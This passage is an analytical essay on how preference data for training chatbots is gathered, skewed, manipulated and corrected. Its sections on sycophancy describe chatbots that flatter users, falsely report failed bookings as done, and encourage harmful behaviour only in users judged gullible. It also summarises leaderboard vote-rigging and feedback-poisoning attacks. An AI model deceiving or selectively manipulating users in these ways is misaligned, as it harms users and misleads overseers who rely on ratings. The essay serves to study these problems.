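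As a remedy, Santy and colleagues prefer games in which playing produces the data. Ad-replacement tasks instead interrupt an unrelated game. GameLabel-10K added check questions and in-game currency, but the comparisons were still separate from the battles. Santy and colleagues admit that games designed to collect data for machine learning have not lasted, although scientific projects such as Foldit, a protein-folding game, have kept their players for years. They also warn that people enjoy different rewards, so a game can overrepresent those who like it.

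### The rater's state of mind

A rater's mood or tiredness could influence a choice as well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, focus on raters under prolonged stress, who they suspect may favour answers that offer immediate emotional support. If a share f of the answers come from people in such a state, and the state shifts their votes by δ, then

observed vote for A = usual vote for A + f × δ

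In one of their examples, 20% of the answers shift by 15 points, which moves the overall vote by 3 points. That is about as large as the selection error in the imaginary pool of 32 million.

As more people answer, moods that push some toward A and others toward B average out, but a state that pushes most people the same way still skews the result.

The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements from preference raters. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, who see far more disturbing material than someone comparing pictures in Candy Crush. For app users, impatience seems more relevant than distress. Contractors may be impatient at different times of day, but an advertising break interrupts everyone, so f could be close to 1. If impatience makes people prefer shorter answers, collecting more votes at advertising breaks won't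 remove the effect.

### How check questions can remove honest disagreement

Check questions may remove people with unusual tastes as well as careless ones, depending on the pass mark and on what counts as a correct answer. By default, Rapidata adds a person to a customer's pool once they have answered at least ten qualification questions and got 75% right, according to its *Custom Audiences*. Rapidata later uses trust scores to weight the votes that decide which option wins.

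Screening raters with check questions is sensible if every question has an indisputable answer, such as the number of ducks in a picture. But suppose a customer wants raters who recognise a considerate chatbot, and three of the ten questions count the gentler of two answers as correct. A careful rater who finds bluntness more considerate gets those three wrong, scores 70% and is excluded from the pool.

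Even two such questions would change the makeup of the pool. Say that 70% of people prefer gentle answers and 30% prefer blunt ones, and that everyone picks the answer they believe is right 95% of the time. If passing a ten-question test takes eight correct answers, about 99% of the gentle group would pass. A person who prefers bluntness would have to get all eight other questions right, a 66% chance (0.95⁸). The blunt group's share of the pool would fall from 30% to about 22%, even though its members were no more careless than anyone else.

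Raters who remain also have a reason to adapt. A rater who notices that blunt choices lead to fewer tasks can start guessing what the customer wants. Because check questions look like ordinary ones, the rater has to guess on every question. The votes then overstate how much raters agree. If the customer uses the winning answers from one round as the correct answers for the next, people who disagree will find it even harder to be accepted as raters.

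Rapidata partly guards against this. Its trust score doesn't depend on agreement with other raters, and it warns customers that a wrong or ambiguous "truth" will keep out good raters and let in bad ones. Other platforms reward agreement directly. According to *Trust Score & Worker Levels*, a guide from a small labelling platform, a worker's score depends on how often their labels match the consensus, and the platform can suspend workers whose scores stay below 0.5. Appen's *How to Calculate a Confidence Score* describes a milder approach, in which the company weights each answer by contributors' trust scores and returns the one with the most support.

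Platforms use or offer these rules, but none has published how many honest dissenters they exclude or how many raters change their answers to fit in. The theoretical case for simple checks is good for factual questions. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that occasionally comparing people's reports with a trusted evaluation can encourage honesty better than many more complicated schemes that compare people with one another. Such checks are hard to apply to questions of taste, because nobody has a trusted answer to compare the reports with.

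### Paying for agreement or for honesty

The ESP Game, which Luis von Ahn introduced in 2004, scored players without using known answers. Two strangers saw the same picture and typed words to describe it, and they earned points when they typed the same word. Thousands of players produced millions of labels, which Santy and colleagues credit with helping to start Google's image search.

Rewarding people for agreeing with each other favours obvious words. *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016) describes a model in which players who want a quick match make little effort and try their most common words first. They would type "dog" before "whippet", which is fine for an image search. In a preference task, the same rule would give someone who likes blunt answers a reason to vote for gentle ones if they expected others to choose those.

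Drazen Prelec, a behavioural economist, proposed an alternative in 2004 called the Bayesian truth serum. It asks people which answer they prefer and also how they think others will vote. As *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) explains, an answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

The average here is the geometric mean. People earn a separate score for accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to take the second question seriously.

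Suppose 70% of raters prefer a gentle answer and 30% a blunt one. People often judge other people's tastes partly by their own, so those who like the gentle answer predict that 20% will choose the blunt one, while those who like the blunt answer predict 30%.

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Chance of matching another rater | Truth-serum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 70% | 76.9% | 70% | −0.09 |
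| Blunt | 30% | 22.6% | 30% | +0.28 |

People who prefer the blunt answer more than double their chance of a reward by lying if the platform pays for agreement, but they do better by telling the truth under the truth serum.

People have to answer before they see the result, so they don't know that claiming to like bluntness would score better. The gentle group thinks that only 20% will choose the blunt answer. If that were true, the gentle answer would score +0.03 and the blunt one −0.08. Each group therefore expects to score higher by answering honestly, as long as others are honest too.

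The truth serum gives people less incentive to answer honestly when they already know how others will answer, or when they give the same answer for different reasons. Prelec identified both conditions, and *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) mentions them while using the method to train chatbots to flatter less. The second condition is probably common in feedback on chatbot answers, since one person may choose an answer because it is short and another because it is kind.

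The form of the reward also matters. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that guarantees of this kind usually assume the reward's value rises in direct proportion to the score, but skipping an advertisement is an all-or-nothing reward. The second question also takes up time in a session that lasts only 25 seconds.

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) presents a system of bonuses and penalties designed specifically for pairwise comparisons, in which each person compares only one pair and makes no predictions. The paper supports the system with proofs and with experiments on two real datasets. There is no public evidence that a company selling preference data uses either method with its raters. Neither method would fix a non-attitude, because rewarding honesty doesn't help when a person has no preference to report.

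### What many brief answers can still tell a company

Defenders of consumer channels can reply that they don't need every tap to be thoughtful. Suppose only 20% of raters have a view about two answers, and three quarters of those prefer A. The rest tap at random. A's share of the vote is then

0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.55

With 1,000 answers, A would win more than 999 times in 1,000 tries. The random taps make the preference look weaker than it is, but they don't change the winner. This is how Rapidata's less accurate raters could still give reliable majorities in Teikari's test.

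Reward models can also tolerate a fair amount of noise. Wu trained a smaller and a larger model on Anthropic's early data after reversing some of the labels at random. With 10% reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by less than one point. The average score gap between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were reversed in the smaller model, and 33% in the larger one. Since a random tap is right half the time, reversing 16% of labels is equivalent to making about a third of all answers random. In Teikari's test, roughly one answer in six looked like a guess, about half that share.

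Wrong labels do more harm when the two options have close scores. When Wu reversed the preferences in the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward models learned almost nothing useful. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less harm. Quick votes are therefore safer for spotting an obvious flaw, such as a six-fingered hand in an image, than for deciding how frank a chatbot should be.

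The defence also depends on careless taps being random. If the 80% without a view lean slightly toward B, perhaps because it is longer or more colourful, and choose A only 43% of the time, the result changes:

0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.43 = 0.494

B now wins, although most people with an opinion prefer A. Shuffling the options deals with a habit of tapping the first one, but it can't remove a preference for longer answers. Noise strengthened that preference in Wu's experiment, where the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% of them were reversed.

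Defenders may still be right that people's answers are less distorted when they choose to do the task unpaid than when they are paid per task. Players who dislike the task can watch an advertisement instead, whereas pieceworkers who turn down a task lose income. The unstable ratings in PluriHarms and Wu's experiment also came from paid workers. But no published study has compared how often app users and paid raters change their minds about the same pairs.

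Rapidata could run such a test fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's questions, but want at least 15 repeats to judge an individual. The typical rater gives only three answers, so Rapidata couldn't judge most raters individually, but it could repeat questions to returning players and estimate consistency for the whole pool. It could also show one wording of a question to a random half of the pool and another wording to the rest, which requires no extra answers.

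Customers can already add an "Unsure" button to Rapidata's tasks. It would let people with no opinion answer honestly, though some would tap it to get back to their game faster, as players did when Zhou let them declare a tie.

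## Who can manipulate the raters, and who can manipulate through them?

People without a firm opinion are the easiest to sway, and several parties have a reason to try. A platform or its customer can steer raters through task design. An AI model can win votes by flattering people or sounding confident. Outsiders can vote dishonestly to promote a product or plant a false claim, and some apparent raters may be fraudsters or machines.

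### How a task steers its raters

The wording of a question can change the result even when nobody intends it to. In a 1941 experiment, Donald Rugg found that 62% of Americans thought the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% thought it should forbid them. Similarly, a company buying preference data may get different winners if it asks which answer is "more respectful" rather than "more useful". Anthropic's two sets of instructions are an extreme case, since the reward models trained on "helpful" and "harmless" choices scored harmful answers very differently.

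*Constraining Participation* (2024) argues that the design of ChatGPT's feedback features narrows what people tell OpenAI. In its survey of 526 users, 76% had given a thumbs up or down, but only 29% had written a comment. Users could not change their feedback afterward, and the design discouraged them from discussing it with one another. When giving feedback, they mostly thought about how well the chatbot had performed. The argument is plausible, but the survey covered only one design, and people may care most about performance whatever the buttons look like.

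Rewards can also affect who answers and how often. A streak, which counts how many days in a row someone has taken part, gives people a reason to answer when they have nothing to say, and gives the most enthusiastic users more votes. A preselected answer would get extra votes from people in a hurry.

### Persuasion disguised as research

Political campaigns have used fake surveys to spread a message. In a push poll, the caller pretends to ask for a voter's opinion in order to tell the voter something damaging about an opponent. Before South Carolina's Republican primary in 2000, voters reported calls asking whether they would be less likely to support John McCain if they knew he had fathered a black child outside marriage. The claim was false; McCain and his wife had adopted a girl from Bangladesh. Companies also use fake surveys to open sales calls, a practice researchers call "sugging",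 short for selling under the guise of research.

The research industry forbids both. The American Association for Public Opinion Research bars its members from selling, fundraising or campaigning under the guise of research. ESOMAR, an international association of research companies, requires its members to keep research separate from selling, under a code it shares with the International Chamber of Commerce. Complying also serves members' own interests, because people who have sat through a fake survey are likely to hang up on a real one.

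A feedback task could be used to persuade people in the same way. A drinks company could ask players which of two pictures of its can looks more refreshing, or a campaign could ask which of two chatbot answers explains an opponent's scandal more clearly. Players would have to look at the content to answer, and asking a million people one such question would cost $4,000 at Rapidata's starting price.

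There is no well-known case of a sponsor doing this, but one would be hard to recognise. Pollsters identify a push poll partly by checking whether it has only a question or two, reaches far more people than a survey needs, and conceals its sponsor. An ordinary ad-replacement task can also have all three features.

Consumer law in the United States and Europe already restricts disguised advertisements, but it mostly covers commerce, so it should deter the drinks company more than the campaign. Rapidata inspects samples of what customers upload, but an inspector would notice a violent picture more easily than a slanted question. The industry codes bind only members, and a company that sells training data doesn't have to join. The player would have seen an advertisement anyway, so the harm comes from the disguise. A platform could remove much of the temptation by naming the customer on the screen.

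### Chatbots that learn to please

A model can learn to manipulate raters without anyone intending it. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

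OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to block launches over such concerns even when user trials look good.

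OpenAI presented this as an early assessment and blamed a combination of changes, so it isn't clear how much harm the thumbs data did alone. OpenAI had also used people's approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so the user trial was poorly suited to revealing that the model had become too sycophantic.

Even a slight taste for agreement among raters can have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a chatbot endorse more of its users' false beliefs. For an ideal training run,

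change in the share of agreeing answers = p × (1 − p) × (a − c) / Z

Here p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the false belief. Training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score/β), then rescales. The average of this factor is a for answers that agree with the user, c for answers that correct the user, and Z for all answers. Sycophancy rises whenever a is larger than c.

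Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction. That gives the agreeing answer a lead of 0.2 points. With β = 0.1 and the correction's score set to zero, c is 1, a is e² or about 7.39, and Z is about 2.28:

0.2 × 0.8 × (7.39 − 1) / 2.28 ≈ 0.45

The chatbot would go from agreeing 20% of the time to 65%. If 55% of raters had preferred the correction instead, it would agree only about 3% of the time.

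The formula implies that a model has little sycophancy to amplify if it almost never endorses false beliefs to begin with. It also implies that, under strong training, a few flattering answers with very high scores can make *a* larger than *c*, even if flattering answers score worse on average. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this changed the behaviour of every setup they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level.

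### Flattering only the people who like it

A chatbot can also learn to manipulate selectively. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, the chatbot had to book flights and other tickets with a tool that failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through.

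In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. When only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and continued to give the others sensible advice. A company that looked at average behaviour could easily miss this. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' results on safety tests. Using other AI models to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

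The vulnerable users were unusually easy to identify, because the researchers had an AI model write hints of gullibility into the users' background descriptions. The chatbot was also small and is now old. The study shows that this kind of feedback can teach targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in products. OpenAI's problem the following spring was less targeted, since the update flattered users in general.

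### Whether people or reward models fall for it

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that automated judges often favored traits such as flattery more than people did. The researchers rewrote chatbot answers to exaggerate one trait at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each trait, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three commercial chatbots that served as judges.

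The models picked the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. Across all five traits, the average correlation between the amount of the trait and people's choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model's choices. People picked the flattering answer about half the time, while the chatbot judges picked it about 75% to 85% of the time.

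The reward models were trained on public preference data in which some of these tendencies were present but mild. When only one of two answers had a structured format, such as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time; when only one had jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models seem to have turned some weak preferences into strong ones. Further training on examples that penalised the exaggerated traits reduced the models' overall disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

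However, the people in this study were judging flattery aimed at someone else, because the researchers had generated the opinionated questions put to the chatbots. Praise for an "insightful question" may look silly to anyone who didn't ask it. ChatGPT users and Arena's visitors ask their own questions, so any flattery is aimed at them. If this difference matters, app players who compare answers to a stranger's question should be less susceptible to flattery than people who rate their own conversations.

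Players have less protection against mistakes that are stated confidently. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF can lead models to mislead raters about factual and coding questions. Even a rater with plenty of time may miss such errors, and a player with 25 seconds for a whole session cannot look anything up.

### Votes cast to move a ranking

Some voters may know which model they want to win before they see the answers. A high place on Arena helps sell a model, which gives companies and their fans a reason to cheat. Arena hides the models' names until people have voted, but Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, could recognise a chosen model from its answers with more than 95% accuracy. In an offline simulation of the site, they needed 696 votes to move the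 second-placed model into first place and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed one there.

The research team, which included Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, told the site about the problem in August 2024. Arena already had bot protection and limited how fast people could vote, and it began to add logins and more bot checks. It said at the time that it knew of no attempt to rig the rankings.

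In a similar simulation in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) improved models' ranks with only hundreds of votes, using the fact that a vote between two models can also shift the position of a third. The gaps between the top models can be tiny. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes from one set of Arena votes swapped the first and second models. Those votes were picked for their influence, so two random votes would almost never have this effect, but someone rigging the ranking would not vote at random.

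In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues trace the weakness to the Borda count, the voting rule behind Bradley–Terry scores. They tested three kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 votes for 55 models: voting dishonestly, asking questions that suit one model, and entering extra models that hurt its rivals. Each could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and combining extra models with chosen questions raised one by 45.

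Supporters of a model that is unusually good at some subject can raise its ranking by asking about that subject and voting honestly every time. Checks on individual votes wouldn't detect this, because only the mix of questions is skewed. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping questions by type and giving each group equal weight. To counter the tactic of entering extra models, they tried giving more weight to wins by stronger models, which cut the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly increased the average gain.

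Rankings with more votes are harder to manipulate, because the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. In this dataset, gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total. A similar gain in Arena's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes, might take around 100,000. Arena's rankings for code and search are closer in size to the dataset, so they are easier to manipulate. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues didn't try this on the live site, where Arena's defences might have stopped them.

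### Feedback meant to plant a claim

Votes can also change what a model treats as true. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed in simulated experiments that one ordinary user could use prompts and ratings to teach small models about imaginary animals, plant false financial news in them and encourage them to write insecure code. The attack took hundreds of interactions and did not noticeably lower the models' scores on a general test.

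Hillel and colleagues ran experiments with imaginary entities in which the attacker supplied a tenth of the 2,000 training examples, a far larger share than one person could contribute to the feedback on a product like ChatGPT. But they cite other research finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If the same is true of feedback, a large user base would offer less protection than it seems to, and companies would need to limit how much any one account can contribute and audit ratings before training on them.

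Ad-replacement tasks give outsiders less room for such attacks. Players don't choose which comparisons they see and, unlike users of chatbots and comparison sites, they don't write the questions.

### Fake raters

Fraud can also come from the company that sells the data. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Hampshire announced charges against eight people in connection with $10 million in fraudulent survey data from two market research firms, Op4G and Slice. According to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a ‘gut punch’ for researchers* (2026), prosecutors say that employees, their friends and relatives, and recruits in several countries filled in surveys for money while posing as genuine respondents. Op4G called its recruits "ants" and often mixed their answers with real ones. A third defendant has since pleaded guilty, according to the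 U.S. Attorney's Office's *Third Man Pleads Guilty*.

Customers had great difficulty spotting the fakes. David Victorson, a psychologist at Northwestern University, had used Op4G for a federally funded study of mindfulness and learned of the fraud as he was about to publish. An FBI agent told him there was no way to know how much of his data was bad, so he collected all of it again. His main findings held up, with slightly different numbers. Other researchers retracted a study of young adults with cancer because they no longer trusted its conclusions.

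Individuals cheat too. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes how the researcher Litman found people trading advice on getting into paid surveys and buying and selling Mechanical Turk accounts. Many apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who knew little English and wanted the money.

Players who skip an advertisement have little reason to go to such trouble. The owner of an app has more reason to, because a feedback company pays for the advertising slots and fake players could earn the owner money. Check questions would catch fake players who tap at random, but not people paid to answer carefully while pretending to be someone else, and they may not catch machines.

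### Machines that pass the checks

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that takes surveys as an invented person and remembers its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. Westwood also calculated that adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents to each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign, which had about 1,600 respondents each, would have changed which candidate was ahead. He considers river samples with open enrolment the most vulnerable, and comparison sites recruit their voters in much the same way.

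Passing a survey's checks is easier than getting into a well-run panel. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood's agent never had to create an account, build a believable history and go unnoticed over many surveys. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the question, but the distinction is fair.

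Two studies have since looked for AI respondents on real platforms. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that in one, funded by Prolific, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies seemed to come from machines, compared with about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that nobody outside Prolific could check its detection tool. In October 2026, independent researchers published higher figures in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). They gave the same tests to respondents on seven platforms and to people who took the survey in person. The share who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% in person. Some of those who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted in text.

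Both studies found the most trouble at Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic recruited its first raters. The problem seems much smaller on most other platforms for now, partly because of cost. An expert who knew all of Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent that was never caught, but completing each survey cost $6.23 and paid $1.

That protection is weaker for feedback tasks. The most effective test in the study was based on how people typed, but a player who taps one of two pictures types nothing. A machine would also do well on questions with known answers, so it could earn a high trust score. Taps would also cost less to fake than long surveys because they take much less computing.

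Even a modest number of machines could distort the data, because their tastes differ from people's. Suppose people choose a flattering answer 50% of the time, AI judges choose it 80% of the time, and a tenth of the raters are secretly machines. The flattering answer then gets

0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.53

of the vote, which is about the same error as in the imaginary pool of 32 million. There is also a more basic objection. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that an AI agent can answer a survey about shampoo fluently without ever having used any. A customer who wants to know whether a synthetic voice sounds natural to Serbians gets no evidence from a machine that claims to be Serbian.

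### "A reward you can't hack"

Rapidata's slogan makes most sense as a claim about reward models, whose flaws a chatbot can learn to exploit. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results suggest that fresh human judgments would catch some of this exploitation, since people often rejected the jargon and vagueness that the models scored highly.

But connecting people directly to a training run can also teach the chatbot to exploit their weak points. If confident mistakes win votes, training will produce more of them, even without a reward model. Trust scores don't prevent this, because someone can count ducks perfectly and still believe a false claim about medicine. Live training also leaves less time to notice a problem. OpenAI needed a few days of public use to recognise that its update had gone wrong, and a system that collects thousands of votes a minute could become much more flattering in that time.

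A customer could test for this by giving a sample of the same comparisons to a second group of raters who have more time and are allowed to look things up. If the first group's approval keeps rising during training and the second group's does not, the model is probably learning to fool people in a hurry.

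## Can a skewed pool be corrected?

Defenders of consumer channels also argue that a company that knows its raters skew young can give older raters' answers more weight. Pollsters do this with nearly every survey, and it costs very little.

### Counting some raters more than others

Suppose 80% of a pool of 1,000 raters are under 35, compared with only 35% of the population. As in the earlier example, young people prefer answer A 70% of the time and older people 30%. A rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool.

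| | Under 35 | 35 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 800 | 200 |
| Share of the population | 35% | 65% |
| Weight | 0.35 / 0.80 ≈ 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.20 = 3.25 |

Without weights, A gets 62% of the vote. With them, it gets

0.35 × 0.70 + 0.65 × 0.30 = 0.44

which is the right answer. To train a reward model this way, a company multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the rater's weight. A bad prediction about an older rater then costs more than seven times as much as one about a younger rater.

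The price is precision, because the result now leans heavily on 200 people. Survey researchers measure the loss with the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.4375² + 200 × 3.25²) ≈ 441

The weighted pool is about as precise as 441 equally weighted raters. On an evenly split question, its typical error is 2.4 percentage points instead of 1.6. A platform that sells answers for less than half a cent each can easily make up for that by collecting more answers.

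### Older people who don't use the app

Now suppose that the older people in the pool are unusual. A 70-year-old who plays phone games and takes feedback tasks may have more in common with a 30-year-old player than with other 70-year-olds. Say that older people who use the app prefer A 50% of the time, while older people in general still prefer it only 30% of the time. The weighted result is

0.35 × 0.70 + 0.65 × 0.50 = 0.57

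and A wins, although 56% of the population prefers B. Weighting has still helped, since the raw vote would have been 66%. But it has removed only 9 of the 22 points of error, and the winner is still wrong. In an ideal training run with β = 0.1, the chatbot would give A about 94% of the time. With the population's true preferences, it would do so 8% of the time.

Weighting by age assumes that, within each age group, people who take part have the same preferences as people who don't. The pool's own data can't show whether this is true. Collecting answers from another 100,000 older players would only make the 57% estimate more precise. Even after weighting, Pew's opt-in samples in 2021 were about twice as far off as the probability panels.

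Weighting on more traits makes the assumption easier to believe. A company could weight by education and hours of phone use as well as age, provided it had reliable population figures for each. How much this would help depends on how well such traits predict preferences, and the evidence is discouraging. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which many people had judged whether the same texts were offensive. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement. Agreement rates for pairs of raters from the same group and pairs from different groups differed by at most 3.1 percentage points.

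A figure like 6.2% is compatible with a sizeable difference between groups. In the two-age-group example, a 26-point gap between young and old would account for only about 6% of the variation in people's votes. So weighting by age can be worth doing. But most disagreement is between people of the same age, sex or nationality, so even after weighting, volunteers may differ considerably from the people they are supposed to represent.

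### What the records contain

A company can weight by age only if it knows each rater's age. *Agreement Is Not Fidelity* (Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad, November 2026), an audit of AI models that imitate human raters, used 23,445 of the votes that Rapidata published from its 2024 study of image generators. It reports that the votes carry no rater identifier. The only details about the voter are country, language and a reliability score, and about half of the votes in the full set lack even these.

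Anyone who downloads those votes can therefore correct for the surplus of Africans in half of the data, but not for the surplus of young people, even though Rapidata had asked raters their age. They also can't tell whether a few enthusiasts cast a large share of the votes, as happened in Zhou's strategy game.

Rapidata's paying customers now also get the age, gender and occupation of some raters, but the company's sample output still has no rater identifiers. The trust scores that Rapidata uses to pick winners could make a skew worse. If the 200 older raters averaged 0.4 and the 800 younger ones 0.5, the older group's share of the total would fall from 20% to about 17%.

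Survey companies that work through apps and websites have handled this better. According to Pollfish's *Default demographic data in your results*, the company collects every respondent's age, gender and country. For its survey product, Google inferred people's age, gender and location instead of asking, marked any it couldn't infer as "unknown", and weighted the responses to match the US Current Population Survey.

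### Privacy against correction

Each extra trait improves the correction but also makes a rater easier to identify. Many people in Serbia are over 65, but far fewer of them also work as nurses and have their phones set to Hungarian. The traits that probably matter most in disputes about values are also the most sensitive. Under the GDPR, religious beliefs, political opinions and ethnic origin belong to a special category that companies may generally process only with explicit consent or under a narrow exception.

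A platform could avoid much of the conflict by doing the correction itself. It could cap the number of answers it counts from any one person, which Rapidata could do with the anonymous identifiers it already uses for quality control. It could also give the customer totals for each age group and country instead of a row for every rater. The customer could still weight the groups, and no rater's occupation would leave the platform. The platform would have to store raters' ages, but it needs those anyway to exclude children.

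A company that throws out ties, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, should also wait until after that step to calculate weights, because ties can be more common in some groups than in others. In the HUMAINE study of chatbot preferences, Petrova and colleagues found that 39% of comparisons by people aged 55 and over were ties on task performance, compared with 32% by people under 35. Throwing out those ties would remove a larger share of the older group's answers.

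### Quotas

A company can set a quota for each group instead of correcting the pool afterwards. If it applied quotas to the example pool after collecting the data, it would have to discard most of the young raters. The 200 older raters would allow a panel of only about 308 people, which is less precise than the weighted pool. It makes more sense to set the quotas beforehand and keep collecting until the older group is large enough. Rapidata warns that its demographic filters may greatly slow responses, and the filters don't cover education, religion or income.

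*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) compared quotas and weights on the same data. It started with PRISM, whose raters had reported their demographics, and set targets for American adults on seven traits: age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The largest panel that could meet all seven targets had 145 of the 1,394 available raters. A lottery chose among the possible panels, with the odds set to give the least likely rater the highest possible chance of selection. The weighted version weighted each rater by their chance of selection in that lottery.

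The researchers trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each version of the data. They tested the copies on 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that a representative group of Americans had helped write. GPT-5.2 judged which answers fitted the principles best.

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Wins against the copy trained on the full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 52.0% |
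| Quota panel | 145 | 5,737 | 61.8% |

The model trained on the quota panel did much better with a tenth of the data. It also won 57.6% of the time against a copy trained on PRISM's own balanced American sample of 230 people. The ranking was the same for two smaller Llama models.

Sana and colleagues prove that training on the weighted pool has the same objective as training on a quota panel, averaged over all the panels the lottery could have drawn. Better demographics alone therefore can't easily explain why weighting gained 2 points over an even split and quotas gained 12.

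Luck may have affected the result, because the researchers trained on a single panel. Repetition may have too, because all the copies trained for the same number of steps, so the quota copy trained on each of its comparisons about 20 times, compared with twice for the full pool. Sana and colleagues checked this by stopping the quota copy's training earlier, and the ranking stayed the same. But the main comparison doesn't include 145 randomly chosen raters, which would have been the clearest test of whether the demographics mattered.

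The panel matched American adults on religion and marital status, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in Britain. Quotas, like weights, assume that people who match a population's traits will also share its preferences.

### Paying for a better sample

Recruiting a better pool costs far more than statistically correcting a skewed one. HUMAINE paid participants £9 an hour for a task that typically took 15 minutes, or about £2.25 per comparison before Prolific's fees. Each comparison included five judgments, so one judgment cost about 45p. Rapidata's starting price is less than half a US cent, though for a few taps rather than a conversation.

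The money paid for enough people in each of 22 groups to estimate how the groups differed. Petrova and colleagues gave each chatbot a general score, plus adjustments for raters' age, ethnicity and politics. Their statistical model pulls the adjustments toward zero unless the data clearly supports a difference, which keeps a few unusual raters from having too much influence. They then combined the adjustments according to census figures. This is a more careful form of weighting, but the participants were still volunteers from Prolific.

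Probability panels address the volunteer problem more directly. PRISM, HUMAINE and Meta's Community Alignment all recruited volunteers and then balanced some or all of them, so they don't show how much a probability sample would change a reward model. At the General Social Survey's $3 an answer, such a sample would cost 750 times as much as Rapidata's answers, though an online panel would be cheaper than in-person interviews. Most panels also cover only one country.

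A company could use a probability panel to check its app raters without buying all its data from the panel. It could ask 1,000 panel members to judge 20 of the comparisons that the app raters had already judged. Even at $3 an answer, this would cost $60,000, about an eighth of what Lambert describes as a smaller data contract. The panel's typical error would be 1.6 points, so the company could easily detect the 13-point error in the example above. If the two groups agreed on most questions, the company could use the app raters' cheaper answers with more confidence.

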